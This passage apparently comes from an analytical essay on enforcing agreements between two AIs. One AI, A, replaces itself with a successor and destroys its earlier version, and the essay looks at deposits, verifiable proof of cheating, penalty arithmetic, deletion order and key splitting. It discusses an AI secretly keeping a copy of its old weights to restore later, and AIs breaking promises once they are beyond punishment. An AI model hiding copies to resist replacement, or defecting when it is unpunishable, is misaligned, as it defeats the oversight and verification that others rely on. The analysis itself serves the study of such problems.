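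### Deposits and proof

A threat to fine A does little to deter it if A can refuse to pay, so B may want a deposit. A neutral party would hold something worth more than 90 to A and give it to B if the earlier version returned. The deposit has to matter to A as it is before the change, because that version decides whether to keep a copy. An AI that wants only paperclips would care about losing steel or factories, but not about a fine that leaves the number of paperclips the same.

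The holder of the deposit also needs proof. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) explains that in Aumann and Lindell's original model, an honest party could detect cheating but not prove it to anyone else, which ruled the model out for many practical uses. In 2012, Asharov and Orlandi added a proof of cheating that any third party can check. According to *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023), such a proof need not reveal the honest parties' private data.

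Software can sometimes collect the penalty automatically. *Cloak* (2021), a design for private calculations linked to a blockchain, aims for *financial fairness*, which means that if at least one party is honest, either the calculation finishes correctly, or the honest parties lose no money and at least one dishonest party pays a penalty.

That works because the cheating happens inside the protocol, where the software can detect it, but a blockchain cannot detect a copy kept on a drive in a locker. A and B would have to define the breach as something they can record, such as a factory order that the successor's weights would not have produced. If network taps had recorded hashes of A's messages, a third party could recompute the order with the successor's weights and confirm the mismatch.

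The deposit would also have to stay in place for a very long time, since the copy can be moved to a new drive before the old one wears out. If tying up 90 costs A 5% a year, A pays 4.5 a year for as long as B worries about the copy. The risk may fall as other AIs improve, because a version ten years out of date might be no match for them.

### When penalties fail

A penalty won't deter an AI that expects to be beyond punishment. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* argues that people could not punish a superintelligence for breaking its word, so it would have no practical reason to keep it. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this with European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. An AI's record of honesty offers little reassurance. Leskelä points out in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* that most agents would prefer to be honest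 while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do when the stakes are high.

The penalty must be larger if the earlier version might be too strong to punish even after B has detected it. Let w be the chance of this. B can then impose the penalty only with probability P × (1 − w). With a 10% chance of detection and w at 50%, that probability is 5%, and the penalty has to exceed 190 instead of 90. As w approaches 1, the required penalty grows without limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly concludes that the stability of agreements between states depends on how much defecting first improves a state's chance of winning the race.

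Penalties also fail if A does not own enough to pay them. If A can lose at most W, B needs a chance of catching A above G / (G + W). An AI with assets worth 40 that could gain 10 by cheating would be deterred only if B had more than a 20% chance of catching it.

Somebody also has to impose the penalty. B may be too weak to do so, and if A and B are the only powers left, there is no third party to do it instead. Research on detection often doesn't address this problem. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, do not specify how states should respond to a violation or what would make the response a deterrent.

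Finally, an enforcer has to know whom to punish. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *How to Count AIs* that AIs can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, so the law first has to establish which AI caused the harm. If the earlier version appeared on a stranger's computer, A could say that a thief had taken the weights. The agreement could avoid this dispute by making A forfeit its deposit whenever the earlier version acts, no matter who is running it. But A would then pay for thefts it could not prevent, and B would have a reason to steal the weights and run them itself.

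### Who deletes first

In the original deal, A changes first and B hands over its factories afterwards. This protects B if A openly refuses to change, but once A has changed and destroyed its earlier version, B could keep the factories. If both AIs have promised to change, each would rather go second. Agreeing to shut down at the same moment doesn't solve this problem. One participant in the discussion with Dai compared it to two people on the telephone agreeing to hang up on the count of three.

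The same participant suggested making the promises conditional. Each AI would replace itself with a version that has the same values plus a new rule to keep the agreement once it has confirmed that the other has adopted the same rule. The AI that changes first risks nothing, because its promise has no effect until the other follows.

This solves the problem of order for changes that the other side can observe. B can watch A's new version being built, but it cannot confirm that A has deleted the old one, so a promise that took effect only after confirmed deletion might never take effect. The two sides also can't delete copies in small steps, as they could hand over factories, because an AI that destroys 99 of its 100 copies can still restore its old version from the one that remains.

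Splitting a key would help, provided that trusted hardware had kept the earlier version encrypted since training. A would hold one half of the key and a neutral party the other:

1. A changes into the successor, and B checks it.
2. B hands over the factories.
3. The neutral party destroys its half of the key, which makes the encrypted copies unreadable whatever A does with the other half.
4. If B fails to hand over the factories, the neutral party uses both halves to restore the earlier version.

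In the last case, the neutral party would need access to A's half, because the successor might not want to be replaced even after B had cheated. Until the third step, the arrangement still allows a rollback, so B has to trust the neutral party not to start one early. If A had ever made an unencrypted copy, destroying the key would achieve nothing.

### Checking before and after a breach

Before B gives anything up, it can watch the successor being built and confirm that banks and suppliers have stopped accepting A's old keys. If it is not satisfied, it can withdraw. Monitoring and penalties take effect only after the earlier version has returned, and they help only if B can still stop the factories or collect the deposit.

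One advantage of checking after a breach is that B only has to notice that the factories are making too many paperclips, whereas before the deal it has to establish that no copy exists anywhere. Such a check can be easy and reliable, and it works equally well whether the earlier version came from a drive, a file of differences or a hidden override.

How much B can rely on inspections depends on how quickly the earlier version could do damage. If it needs months to turn the factories against B, a weekly inspection leaves plenty of time to respond. If it can seize B's assets within an hour, B has to prevent the breach or keep those assets out of the deal.
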